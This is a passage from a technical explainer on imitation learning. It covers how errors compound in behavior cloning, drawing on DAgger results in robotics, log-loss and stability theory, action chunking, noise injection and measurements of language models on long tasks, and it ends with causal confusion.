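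The corrections account for only part of this improvement. The system also trained a second network to estimate how far each trial was from success, and used the estimates to favor actions that brought progress. On a simpler task, folding T-shirts and shorts, two rounds without corrections raised the number of items folded per hour by 50%. Amin and colleagues consider corrections useful mainly for large mistakes, because a takeover interrupts the robot, operators vary in quality, and they cannot easily improve subtle things such as speed. The theory assumes an expert whose answers have none of these defects.

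*Pixel-UMI* (2026) reports a larger effect from corrections on two tasks, folding a box and hanging up a jacket. A policy trained only on human demonstrations completed an average of 6.8% of the task when it ran on the robot. One round of DAgger raised this to 50.7%, and a second to 79.8%. Each round let the robot get further into the task, so people could correct mistakes at stages that earlier policies had not reached. The initial score was probably low partly because a human body differs from a robot's, which is a separate problem from compounding error.

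Progress fell only to 73.4% when the researchers removed the human demonstrations from the final training data and kept just the robot's corrected rollouts. The demonstrations had already served their main purpose of producing a first policy good enough for people to correct.

Results elsewhere are mostly favorable too. In *Recova* (2026), DAgger raised a robot's average success rate from 23.8% to 77.5%. On one task, drawing a mahjong tile, people had to take over in seven of eight episodes in the first round and in none of seven in the fourth. But corrections don't always help. In *DexHiL* (2026), a robot hand trained with a plain variant of DAgger picked up a plush toy in 4 of 20 trials, compared with 7 for a policy trained without corrections during rollouts. A method that made more careful use of the moments around each takeover succeeded in 13. The samples are small, but they suggest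 that how people give corrections can matter as much as whether they give them.

### Nobody to ask in internet video

All of these methods need someone who can respond to what the policy has just done. The people in Standard Intelligence's videos acted before the policy existed, so nobody can show them the merge dialog and ask what they would do next.

A developer can hire other people to correct the policy, as robotics companies do, although Foster and colleagues note that access to an expert during training is costly or infeasible in many applications. The corrected policy would copy the people in the videos on familiar screens and the hired experts on unfamiliar ones. Its behavior after a mistake would depend on how good the experts' corrections were and whether it had made that kind of mistake while they were watching. A developer can also disturb demonstrators while they work so that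 the recordings include recoveries, but this too requires demonstrators who are still available.

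## When cloning alone is enough: discrete actions and log loss

A developer with only recordings can sometimes avoid the T²ε penalty. Foster and colleagues traced the penalty to one way of scoring and analyzing a cloned policy. They showed that ordinary cloning with log loss can have an error bound that grows only in proportion to T, even where mistakes are irreversible. The bound doesn't require access to the expert during training, but it depends on several assumptions about the expert and the model, some of which don't hold for recordings of people.

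### Scoring the whole demonstration

Log loss, the training loss described earlier for discrete actions such as key presses, adds −ln π(a | o) at each step. The sum over one demonstration is −ln of the probability that the policy would have made all of the demonstrator's choices. Minimizing log loss therefore picks the policy under which the complete recordings are most probable. This is maximum likelihood estimation, and statisticians have standard results on how quickly its error shrinks with more data.

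Those results measure the error as a squared Hellinger distance. Let P(τ) be the probability of a complete trajectory τ when the expert acts, and Q(τ) the same probability when the policy acts. Then

D² = Σ (√P(τ) − √Q(τ))²

where the sum runs over all possible trajectories. D² is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 2 if they have no trajectory in common. Suppose the expert always produces the same trajectory and the policy reproduces it with probability 0.9. That trajectory contributes (1 − √0.9)² ≈ 0.003 and all the others together contribute 0.1, so D² is about 0.103. For an expert who never varies, D² is always within a constant factor of the probability that the policy departs from the expert at any point in the rollout.

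After n demonstrations, with probability at least 1 − δ, cloning with log loss achieves

D² ≤ 2·ln(|Π|/δ)/n

Here Π is the policy class (the set of policies that training can choose from), |Π| is its size, and δ is the allowed probability that an unlucky set of demonstrations makes the bound fail. The horizon T does not appear in the bound. The bound requires realizability, the assumption that the class contains a policy identical to the expert's.

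### From T² to T

For a deterministic expert, who always takes the same action in the same situation, Foster and colleagues proved that

J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + 4R·D²

where R is the largest total cost that a rollout can have. If every step can cost up to 1, then R = T and the bound grows linearly with the horizon. If the only possible cost is a single failure at the end, R is 1 and the length of the task makes no difference.

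The proof has three steps.

1. If the policy and the expert agree at every step of a rollout, they pay the same cost. The extra cost is therefore at most R times the probability that they disagree somewhere.
2. This probability is the same whichever of them is acting, because until the first disagreement they take the same actions and reach the same situations.
3. For a deterministic expert, the probability is at most 4D².

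The second step removes covariate shift from the calculation, because only the first disagreement counts and it always happens in a situation that the expert also reaches.

None of this contradicts the three-situation task in which cloning reaches T²ε, because the quadratic growth there comes from holding ε fixed while T increases. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the policy went wrong at the start with probability 0.1, for an expected cost of 10. If the task becomes ten times longer, the start is one step in a thousand, so with ε still at 0.001 the policy goes wrong there every time, and the expected cost rises to 1,000. But a longer task doesn't make the start harder to learn. Each demonstration still shows it once, so the same number of demonstrations should still leave an error probability of about 0.1 there, for an expected cost of about 100.

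With a class of a million policies, 10,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, D² is at most 0.0034 and the extra cost is at most 1.3% of the steps, whether the invoicing run lasts ten minutes or ten hours. For the ten-minute run, the older analysis gives a bound about thirty times the largest possible cost, ignoring constant factors.

In general, no method can guarantee better than linear growth. Foster and colleagues showed this by constructing a task with two situations and two actions, where the limit holds even if the method can query the expert throughout and every mistake is easy to undo.

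The choice of loss matters less if the fit is perfect. A policy from a suitable class that makes no mistakes on the demonstrations has the same linear guarantee even if training only counted mistakes. But if training leaves a mistake rate of ε, the policy can fall short of the demonstrator's performance by as much as T²ε, whereas a small excess of log loss per demonstration adds a shortfall that grows only linearly with T.

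### One policy for every step

The guarantees can still depend on the horizon T through the size of the policy class, |Π|. With S situations and A actions, there are A^S policies that use the same rule at every step, so ln |Π| is S·ln A. If the policy has a separate rule for each step, ln |Π| is T times as large, and demonstrations of one step no longer help in learning the rules for the others. The guarantees for a deterministic expert then grow with T as follows.

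| Possible cost | One rule shared by all steps | A separate rule for each step |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1 for the whole rollout | No growth | T |
| Up to 1 at every step | T | T² |

The quadratic entry, which Rajaraman and colleagues analyzed, is unavoidable for a learner that has only recordings. DAgger has a provable advantage in this case if recoverability is low. Practical systems nearly always use the same network weights at every step, so they belong in the middle column.

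The bound requires far more demonstrations for a large network than for a class of a million policies. A network with a billion 16-bit weights has up to 2^16,000,000,000 possible settings, so ln |Π| is about 11 billion and the required number of demonstrations is in the trillions. Measuring complexity more finely than by counting policies can reduce this number. For policies that are linear in d fixed features, for example, D² shrinks roughly as d/n. For large networks, the theory is better evidence about how error scales with T than about how many recordings are enough.

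### Demonstrators who vary

People are not deterministic. Two clerks may fill in the same invoice in different orders, and one clerk may do it differently on different days. The bound on D² still holds if the class contains a policy that chooses each action with the same probabilities as the clerks. But even that policy would often choose a different action from a clerk at a given step, so a disagreement no longer signals a mistake, and the three-step proof fails.

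Foster and colleagues' bound for a stochastic expert is roughly √(σ²·ln(|Π|/δ)/n), plus a term like the one for a deterministic expert. Here σ² measures how much the expert's own random choices affect the outcome. It is the squared change in expected total cost when the expert chooses an action, averaged over the expert's behavior and summed over all steps. If a clerk sometimes presses Tab and sometimes clicks on the next field, this adds nothing to σ² because the result is the same.

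In the worst case, σ is as large as T. The number of demonstrations needed to keep the total extra cost below a fixed amount then grows with T², compared with T for a deterministic expert. Halving the extra cost takes four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. Foster and colleagues proved that no method, even one that queries the expert, can avoid this in general.

Let ũ be the most that any one action can change the expected total cost, for better or worse, if the expert continues afterwards. This is a stricter version of recoverability, which counts only changes for the worse. Since σ² is at most ũ²T, a small ũ brings the number of demonstrations needed back to linear growth in T. In invoicing, ũ would be small if a clerk could fix any slip within seconds and no shortcut saved much time. It would be large if clerks sometimes made a choice that decided how the rest of the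 session went, such as whether to merge two supplier records.

### The same conditions in training and use

The bound compares the policy with the expert in the same environment, from the same mix of starting situations. It no longer applies if the invoice form is redesigned, or if the policy is used at a firm whose invoices are harder than the recorded ones. The demonstrations must also be complete, independent samples of what the expert does. Internet video probably doesn't meet this requirement, because people cut out dull stretches and tend to publish the attempts that worked.

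Seo, Lee and colleagues (2024) study such uneven recordings in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Behavioral Cloning via Robust Stationary Distribution Correction*. One example is cameras that record at different rates in different rooms. Every recorded action is still the expert's, but the rooms appear in the wrong proportions, and cloning loses its guarantee if the mismatch is large. Their method gives extra weight to the situations where the policy copies the expert worst, but only in combinations that some policy could produce by acting in the environment. This can correct the proportions of the recorded situations, but it can't make up for a room that no camera recorded.

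### Experiments with trained experts

Foster and colleagues tested how the horizon T affects cloning in Walker2d, where a simulated two-legged figure learns to walk, and in the Atari shooting game BeamRider. They varied T from 50 to 500 steps and rescaled the rewards so that the expert averaged 1 at every length. Under this scaling, the theory predicts that the clone's shortfall will not grow with T. In Walker2d, the shortfall was about the same at every horizon. In BeamRider, it shrank slightly as T increased, perhaps because longer demonstrations contain more data.

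The result was different for text generation, where a small language model had to complete strings of three kinds of brackets, closing every bracket in the right order. With the number of demonstrations fixed, the clone's shortfall grew with the length of the string. The researchers attribute this to the task, since longer strings need a more complex policy and therefore a larger class of policies. A rough measure of the expert network's complexity did rise with length. In a simple driving game, both that measure and the shortfall rose only a little.

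In one Walker2d training run, held-out log loss tracked the clone's reward closely. Held-out squared error predicted reward less well, and some policies with almost the same squared error earned different rewards.

These experiments satisfy the theory's assumptions by design. The walking and BeamRider experts were networks trained by reinforcement learning, made deterministic by always taking the average or most probable action. Each clone had the same architecture as its expert, so it could represent the expert's policy exactly. The results confirm the theory when its assumptions hold, but none of the demonstrations came from people.

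### When no available policy matches the expert

A class of policies used to model human behavior probably never contains an exact copy of the human. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, give several reasons for this misspecification. For instance, the network may be too small, or it may receive only the current observation while the expert uses the whole history. The paper compares the trained policy with the best policy in the class.

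With log loss, the gap between the best available policy and the one selected can grow with the horizon. Suppose the best available policy has a D² of 0.0001. Ignoring constant factors, log loss can select a policy with a D² of 0.01 when T is 100, and one that bears little resemblance to the expert when T is 10,000. More demonstrations do not help, because the worse policy has the lower log loss.

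That preference goes wrong in the extreme case where a policy gives zero probability to an action in the demonstrations, because its log loss is then infinite. Suppose one clerk in ten thousand used an odd keyboard shortcut. A policy that matched every other clerk perfectly but ruled out the shortcut would have a higher loss than any policy that allowed it, however poor the rest of that policy's behavior. Setting a minimum probability for every action removes the infinite penalty but not the growth with T.

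Changing the loss doesn't remove the growth either, as long as training adds up a separate loss for each step. Rohatgi and colleagues proved that every such method, including some that query the expert, can lose a factor proportional to T. An estimator that compares policies on whole trajectories avoids the growth but is impractical to optimize. They also proved, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no efficient algorithm can come close to matching that estimator for a simple family of sequence models.

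The proof of the barrier uses an artificial case in which every step has separate parameters and the best policy in the class differs from the expert by only 2^−T, so it is uncertain how much of the effect appears in ordinary networks. Still, the proof shows that the linear guarantee can fail even when the class contains a policy very close to the expert.

### The (1 − e)^n argument

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of its next input. Its basic training is a form of behavior cloning, in which it learns to predict the next token of human text with log loss. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has argued that such models are doomed on long outputs. His slide, quoted in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, gives the probability that an answer of n tokens is correct as (1 − e)^n, where e is the chance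 that a token leaves the set of correct answers. On the slide, he calls the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

With e = 0.01, the formula gives a 37% chance that a 100-token answer is correct, and a 0.004% chance for 1,000 tokens. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but identifies three assumptions behind it: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and errors are never repaired. Only the independence assumption appears on the slide. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, reports that LeCun called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview.

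If errors cluster in some answers, more answers are entirely correct than the formula predicts. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) proposes a model in which errors concentrate in a few key tokens, while grammar and context nearly determine the rest. If 20 tokens in a 1,000-token answer each have a 1% chance of being wrong and the others have none, the answer is entirely correct 82% of the time.

Recovery changes the result even more. Miranda suggests modeling two states, on track and off track, with some chance of returning at each step. If a model leaves the track with probability 0.01 per step and returns with probability 0.1, its chance of being off track levels off at about 9%, however long the task. In Kääriäinen's sequence the two probabilities are equal, so the agent ends up wrong half the time. Returning doesn't undo lasting damage, but a programmer who finds a bug can often still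 deliver a working program. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) gives a more formal version of the compounding argument, and it too assumes that later tokens never undo an earlier error.

The formula also treats e as given, although training determines it. Under realizability, the Hellinger bound holds for text of any length. On any measure of quality between 0 and 1, the model's text scores on average at most D below the human text. Longer answers are therefore less reliable only if they need a larger model class or the class lacks a good match for the human writers.

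### Measurements on long tasks

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether the error rate stays constant. They gave language models a list of words, each with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even Qwen3-32B, the best open model in this test, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on.

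To find out why, the researchers rewrote the earlier turns so that a chosen share of the model's answers was wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as that share rose, so past errors made new ones more likely. Larger models handled a long, correct history better but were still vulnerable to an incorrect one. The researchers attribute this to models learning to produce the most likely continuation, since a transcript full of errors probably continues with more of them.

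Versions of Qwen3 trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering did not have this weakness, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reasoning also let models do much longer calculations in a single turn. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, which corresponds to about one unrepaired error in 10,000 steps.

Errors can also build up inside a model. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers* (2026), Raju and Netrapalli propose that small inaccuracies in a network's attention mechanism accumulate until they cross a threshold and produce a wrong token. Their formula, with two adjustable parameters, closely matched the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek R1 on a variety of repetitive tasks, with some deviations.

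For realistic work, the main evidence comes from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates how long tasks can get, measured by the time humans need for them, before a model's success rate falls to 50%. Most of the tasks involve software. By May 2026, METR was warning that its current tasks could not give reliable estimates above 16 hours. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) adds that the estimates have become more sensitive to analysis choices as models approach the limits of the task collection. Even so, to succeed on tasks of this length, a model must rarely make errors it can't recover from. If such a task takes 100,000 tokens, a 50% success rate under LeCun's formula requires an e of about 7 in a million.

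Toby Ord proposed an agent version of the formula in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). If an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time, its success rate halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount. An agent that succeeds on half of one-hour tasks would succeed on a quarter of two-hour tasks. Ord abandoned the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), because a more flexible curve fitted to METR's data implied that the failure rate falls as a task proceeds.

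Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that such curves cannot establish whether the failure rate falls during a task. Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and a mix of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve even if the failure rate within every task is constant or rising. METR's data contain such a mix. On tasks near GPT-5's 50% horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times, and if each run were an independent coin flip, all six would agree on only about 3% of the tasks.

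Zhao also ran a controlled test of a small reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, on chains of simple calculations in which each step used the previous result. The model attempted 100 chains eight times each at two lengths. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the same chain continued to step 48. In a follow-up, the longer list of numbers in the prompt accounted for most of the difference. Failures also became more frequent as the longer runs progressed. Under a constant-error formula, the chance of getting all 48 steps right would be the square of the chance for the first 24, but the actual figure was about 50 percentage points lower.

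Current models' success on long tasks may not be due to cloning alone, because they are also trained with reinforcement learning after imitation. In this stage, a model acts, receives a score for the outcome, and adjusts toward what worked, so its training includes the consequences of its own mistakes. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this makes a model less likely to continue whatever pattern it sees, although their reasoning models also ran without access to their earlier reasoning, which may have helped. A policy cloned only from human video isn't trained on the consequences of its own actions.

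## Stability and exponential error in continuous control

The log-loss guarantee relies on the clone reproducing the expert's actions exactly through most rollouts. A clone can do this with key presses, but not with steering angles or joint torques, which are real numbers. If a driver turns the wheel by 3.2174 degrees, a good clone might turn it by 3.2169. The clone therefore disagrees with the expert at step 1 of every rollout, so D² takes its largest value, 2, and the bound by Foster and colleagues exceeds the largest possible cost.

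*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) illustrates the problem with a curve that a learner must estimate from n exact points. The average error can fall to about 1/n, yet the chance of predicting a new value exactly can remain zero. A useful theory of continuous control therefore has to account for how far apart two actions are and whether small differences grow.

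### One error, three outcomes

Suppose a cloned driver's steering puts the car an extra 0.001 meters off the expert's path at every step, and whatever deviation already exists is multiplied by g. The deviation then follows

dₜ₊₁ = g·dₜ + 0.001

| Multiplier g | Deviation after 50 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | just under 0.01 m | just under 0.01 m |
| 1 | 0.05 m | 0.1 m |
| 1.1 | 1.2 m | 138 m |

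With g = 0.9, the deviation stays below 0.01, because at that size the 10% shrinkage would cancel the new error. With g = 1.1, old errors grow faster than new ones arrive. The clone's error per step is the same in all three rows, so a test on recorded driving would give the same result for each.

The multiplier depends on both the physical system and the policy's reactions. A system is open-loop stable if disturbances die out under a fixed sequence of actions that doesn't respond to them, as with a pendulum hanging in air. It is closed-loop stable under a particular policy if disturbances die out when that policy reacts to them. A broom balanced on a palm falls over without feedback, but a skilled person's reactions can make it closed-loop stable.

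Simchowitz and colleagues use a strict form of this idea. Let two runs start in states x₁ and x′₁ and take actions aₖ and a′ₖ. The system is exponentially stable if, for some C ≥ 1 and some ρ between 0 and 1, every such pair satisfies

‖xₜ₊₁ − x′ₜ₊₁‖ ≤ C·ρᵗ·‖x₁ − x′₁‖ + Σ C·ρᵗ⁻ᵏ·‖aₖ − a′ₖ‖

where the sum runs over steps k = 1 to t. The influence of an old difference shrinks by the factor ρ at each step. The first row of the table has C = 1 and ρ = 0.9. For closed-loop stability, the same inequality must hold with the policy's reactions built into the system, so that the actions in the formula are disturbances added to the policy's own.

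If the clone keeps the system stable, compounding is mild. The extra cost is at most (2 + L)·C/(1 − ρ) times the clone's summed error on the expert's states, where L is the most that the clone's action can change per unit change in the state. This bound assumes that the cost also changes gradually. With C = 1, ρ = 0.9 and L = 1, the factor is 30, however long the task is. But even if the expert keeps the system stable, a clone trained on the expert's demonstrations may not.

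### The exponential lower bounds

Simchowitz and colleagues constructed a family of seemingly favorable tasks. The dynamics and the expert are smooth and deterministic, and disturbances die out exponentially with or without the expert's feedback. After n demonstrations, a clone's error on the expert's states, the usual measure of learning, can be as low as about η, which shrinks as a power of n.

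The theorem concerns simple policies. These look only at the current state, respond smoothly to it, and add the same random noise in every state, if they add any. For every learning method that returns such policies, at least one task in the family has an expected extra cost of at least a constant times

min(1.05ᵀ·η, 1/(ML²))

Here L limits how steeply the policy can respond to the state, and M limits how sharply that response can bend. The factor 1.05ᵀ is about 130 for T = 100 and 17,000 for T = 200. The second term caps the growth, and the cap is lower when policies are allowed to be less smooth.

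The bound applies to the policy however it was trained, so it covers methods that try to infer the expert's goal, and even methods given the true cost, as long as they learn only from demonstrations. A learner given the dynamics could avoid the bound by considering only policies that keep the system stable.

If the dynamics may be open-loop unstable, the result holds without such a restriction on the policy. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that every method that learns only from expert demonstrations, even if its policies use randomness or memory, has an expected extra cost of at least a constant times min(2ᵀ·η, 1) on some task. The expert in these tasks still recovers from disturbances. For T = 100, the proof needs a state with at least 43 dimensions. Both results are about worst cases, so they do not imply errors of this size for every broom or walking robot.

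### Two systems that look the same in the recordings

The proofs rely on demonstrations that leave the system's dynamics ambiguous. In a simplified version, the state is one number, x, and the next state is either 1.1x + a or −1.1x + a, where a is the action. The expert stays at zero, where the two systems behave identically, so the learner cannot tell from the recordings which system it faces.

Suppose the clone makes a small mistake and x becomes 0.001. The right correction is −1.1x in one system and +1.1x in the other. Near zero, a smooth policy that outputs 0 at x = 0 acts roughly like a = kx for some k. It therefore multiplies the error by about 1.1 + k in the first system and −1.1 + k in the second. No k makes both factors smaller than 1 in absolute value. The best compromise, k = 0, lets the error grow by 10% per step in either system.

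Both of those systems are unstable without control. The full proof uses two coordinates to get the same conflict from stable systems. With one choice of its parameters, the first coordinate would grow by 25% per step in system 1, but a coupling to the second coordinate stabilizes it. In system 2, the first coordinate is multiplied by −0.9375 at each step, so it shrinks in magnitude on its own. The relevant demonstrations vary only the second coordinate, and both experts respond with the same action, which cancels that coordinate's effect on the first.

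A clone that copies this response also removes the coupling that kept system 1 stable. Whether errors in the first coordinate grow then depends on the clone's own response to them, k. System 1 multiplies those errors by 1.25 + k, so they shrink only if k is below −0.25. System 2 multiplies them by −0.9375 + k, so they shrink only if k is above −0.0625. No value of k meets both conditions, so errors grow in at least one system. Even with the best compromise, they grow by about 9% per step, or nearly 8,000-fold in 100 steps. Taking no action would keep both systems stable, but it would not copy the expert.

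The first small error comes from a separate part of the task, where the expert's action follows a complicated curve that the clone can learn only approximately. The clone's mistake there shifts the first coordinate. The expert never makes this mistake, so no recording shows how to correct it.

Simchowitz and colleagues trained policies on a four-dimensional version of the task with 8,192 demonstrations and ran them for up to 32 steps. As an ordinary clone trained, its error on held-out demonstrations fell but its error in rollouts rose. Random actions did worse than the learned policies at first but better in the end, because the stable dynamics kept their errors from accumulating.

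A less simple policy can avoid this failure. In the one-number version, it could alternate between applying −1.1x and +1.1x. One of the two is right, so the error is gone after at most two steps. It could also use the system's response to its first action to identify which system it is in. Both methods are specific to this example, but robot developers already use a more general departure from simple policies.

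### Action chunking when the dynamics are stable

With action chunking, a policy predicts several actions at once and executes them without new observations in between. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, show why this can help even though the policy cannot react to surprises during a chunk. If the dynamics are open-loop stable, an existing error shrinks while the chunk runs, and the clone's faulty reactions cannot enlarge it until the next observation.

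As a rough illustration, suppose the dynamics shrink errors by 10% per step and one faulty reaction can triple them. After 11 steps without a new observation, the error is 3 × 0.9¹¹ ≈ 0.94 times its original size. If a reaction could multiply errors by ten, 22 steps would be enough to shrink the error below its original size. The necessary chunk length grows only with the logarithm of the factor by which a reaction can multiply the error.

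Zhang and colleagues proved that with long enough chunks, the squared deviation in rollouts is at most a constant times the squared error on demonstrations, and the constant does not depend on T. The theorem requires stable dynamics and chunks that would keep some imagined version of the system stable, though that version need not resemble the real system. Their experiments did not enforce the requirement on chunks, and chunking still helped. On a six-dimensional version of the hard task, policies with chunks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 actions all had training errors of at most one in a million. Policies with one-action chunks, which observe the system at every step, still had exponential error in rollouts, and longer chunks reduced it.

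Robot arms often meet the stability condition because the policy only sets where the hand should go, and a fast low-level controller moves the joints. Zhang and colleagues tested chunking on a simulated arm that had to assemble a frame and hang a tool on it. Executing somewhat longer chunks greatly improved the success rate, while predicting a long chunk and executing only its first action helped much less. Success fell again with very long chunks, since executing 32 actions meant about a second and a half without new observations. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner without a stabilizing low-level controller, chunking severely hurt performance.

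*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) gives a partly different explanation. It compares chunking with policies that choose a new action at every step based on an observation from several steps earlier. An older observation contains less accumulated error, so it is closer to what the demonstrator saw. These delayed policies also handle pauses better than policies that use only the current image. People opening a drawer tended to stop for several steps at the handle, and the current image doesn't show how long the pause has lasted.

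| Success rate in simulation | One action from the current image | Action chunks | One action from an older image | One action, delay chosen at random each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 (90 manipulation tasks) | 68.9% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 93.6% |
| Tool Hang | 28.0% | 75.2% | 51.6% | 71.8% |

On Libero-90, a fixed delay did better than chunking, so observing less often cannot fully explain chunking's benefit. On Tool Hang, a fixed delay recovered only half of the benefit, but a random delay recovered most of it. Lazzati and colleagues think chunked policies also gain from combining predictions made from observations of different ages, much as averaging several models reduces error.

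They also proved that, without assuming stability, the worst-case error grows at the same rate for chunks and delays of k steps, on the order of (k + 1)^(T/k) rather than 2ᵀ. For T = 100 and k = 10, this lowers the factor from about 10³⁰ to 26 billion, still far too large for a useful guarantee. The bound that does not grow with T requires the stability that Zhang and colleagues assume. Their account also explains the failure on HalfCheetah, but experiments by Lazzati and colleagues show that stability is not the only reason chunking works with human demonstrations.

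### Noise injected while the expert acts

For unstable dynamics, the lower bound rules out any remedy that leaves the demonstrations unchanged. Zhang and colleagues instead change how the expert's data is collected. While the expert acts, software adds a small random disturbance to each action before the system executes it. The expert has to correct the resulting deviations, and the recordings include those corrections.

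The method labels each state with the action the expert intended, without the noise, and leaves some demonstrations undisturbed. The paper shows why the undisturbed demonstrations are necessary with an example in which the expert always returns the state to zero in one step. In a system with many dimensions, random disturbances of a given strength nearly all have about the same length, so the noisy recordings contain states at that distance from zero and almost none at zero. A clone can match the expert on every recorded state and still act wrongly at zero, where the undisturbed expert spends its time.

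Zhang and colleagues proved that when noise is added to half of the demonstrations, the squared deviation in rollouts is at most proportional to T times the squared error on the demonstrations. The result requires that the expert can stabilize the system, that the expert, clone and dynamics are smooth, and that the noise is not too strong. The dynamics do not have to be stable by themselves.

Random noise suits this purpose because it enters the system through the actions, as the clone's mistakes do. Noise therefore pushes the state furthest in the directions where the system amplifies mistakes most. As a result, the recordings contain the most information about the most dangerous deviations, and the expert does not need to visit every possible state.

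The experiments used HalfCheetah and Humanoid, a simulated human figure whose run ends if it falls. The experts were networks trained by reinforcement learning. Each run lasted 300 steps, and for each setting the researchers trained five clones and tested them on 100 new runs. They tried noise strengths from 0 to 1 on HalfCheetah and from 0.05 to 0.25 on Humanoid, where strong noise made the expert fall. For comparison, they ran DAgger and DART, which adapts the noise to the current clone's errors. Both methods used the same number of demonstrations, split over five rounds.

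On HalfCheetah, strong enough noise improved the clones considerably, and they matched DAgger and DART even though the expert's data came from a single round of collection. On Humanoid, noise injection was more reliable than DAgger or DART. DAgger sometimes did poorly there because the early clones performed so badly that the situations they reached were of little use.

Clones improved when the labels were the intended actions, but training on the noisy actions was, in the paper's word, "catastrophic". At strength 1, the noise shifted each of HalfCheetah's six action values by about 0.4, on a scale from −1 to 1. The share of undisturbed demonstrations mattered little once there were enough disturbed ones.

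### Demonstrations that are already spread out

Deliberate noise may be unnecessary if the expert's ordinary behavior covers enough nearby states. Simchowitz and colleagues call a set of demonstrations well-spread if probability changes only gradually between neighboring states and few states lie near the edge of the covered region. Plain cloning then avoids exponential error even in an open-loop unstable system, as long as the expert stabilizes it and both expert and clone are smooth. The bound on how much worse the clone can perform than the expert is proportional to T times the clone's error on the demonstrations, plus a term for the states near the edge.

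This condition removes the ambiguity in the two-system proof. If the demonstrations included small deviations in the first coordinate, they would show which correction the expert makes. A smooth clone accurate on those states could not be badly wrong on nearby states.

The theorem requires demonstrations to be well-spread at every step after the first. Simchowitz and colleagues say the argument extends easily to demonstrations that are well-spread only when pooled over all steps, so variation in where people start would also count toward the spread. They also expect it to cover well-spread states labeled with perfect expert actions, but leave the details to later work.

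### What recordings of many people could supply

People in internet videos act without injected noise, but many of them still make mistakes. A beginner who overshoots the "Save" button and moves the cursor back shows a correction that an expert's direct movement would not. Recordings of many people, with different habits and starting points, may therefore have some of the spread that the theorem requires. Edited videos of skilled people may lack this spread because they show few errors and recoveries.

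This application to human video is a conjecture. The theorem assumes one deterministic expert who responds correctly in every state, but a crowd includes people who would respond differently to the same screen. It also assumes a smooth spread over numerical states, and it isn't clear what that would mean for screens full of windows and dialogs. Neither Simchowitz and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tested it on this kind of video.

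Beginners' mistakes also come with the wrong labels. If someone clicks below "Save", the inferred action is the stray click, not the intended one. This corresponds to training on the noisy actions in the noise experiments. The harm may be smaller in human video, since people don't slip at every step and often recover properly within their next few actions. A developer could try to remove the slips and keep the recoveries, but would need a way to tell them apart.

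It is also hard to tell from recordings whether the dynamics are stable. *DRAP* (Ludwig, 2026) uses expert robot data to estimate how strongly small disturbances grow at each moment of a task, but presents the result as a relative indicator, not a proof of stability.

### Keyboard and mouse

Key presses and mouse buttons are discrete, so the log-loss results can apply to them, subject to the conditions on the expert and the model. Mouse movement falls between discrete and continuous control. A screen has a finite number of pixels, and a policy can choose among a finite set of movements. If that set contains every movement in the recordings, treating movement as discrete loses nothing. However, people's movements vary so much at the pixel level that the weaker guarantee for stochastic experts is the relevant one.

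With coarser bins, each action carries a rounding error. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (Cao and Xie, 2026) analyzes log loss with these errors, assuming stable dynamics and policies whose action probabilities change smoothly with the state. It bounds the extra cost by the usual term for limited data plus a constant times T²q, where q is the average rounding error. More demonstrations reduce only the first term. Ignoring the constant, the second term is 1 when q = 0.0001 and T = 100, which is 1% of the largest possible cost. Simchowitz and colleagues' lower bounds imply that without these stability and smoothness conditions, rounding errors can compound exponentially.

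Cao and Xie also found fixed bins safer than learned codes. A learned code can have a small average error on the expert's actions yet assign very different codes to nearly identical actions. They constructed a stable system in which this inconsistency made the total cost grow in proportion to T, even with unlimited data and a tiny average error. Latent actions learned from video might have a similar weakness, although the proof only covers codes for known actions.

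Cursor movement is fairly harmless by itself. If each action moves the cursor relative to its current position, an uncorrected error persists without growing, as in the middle row of the table, and the edges of the screen limit the total error. A policy that sees the cursor can also correct its position on the way to the button. Clicking is more dangerous because a click three pixels too low may still hit "Save", while one four pixels too low opens the merge dialog. This jump violates the smoothness that the continuous results assume, and after it the size of the original error no longer matters.

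## Copying the wrong cause: hidden information and self-generated evidence

A policy can predict a demonstrator's actions well by relying on cues that accompany those actions without causing them. Researchers call this causal confusion. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, describe a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network whose input includes the dashboard can learn to brake whenever the light is on.

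This rule fits the recordings because braking lasts for many steps. Suppose the recording has ten steps a second and the driver makes one three-second stop per minute. The rule is wrong at the step where braking starts, because the light is still off, and at the first step after braking ends, because the light is still on. That is 2 errors in 600 steps, or about 0.3%. But a policy that follows the rule on the road never brakes, because the light stays off until something else applies the brake.

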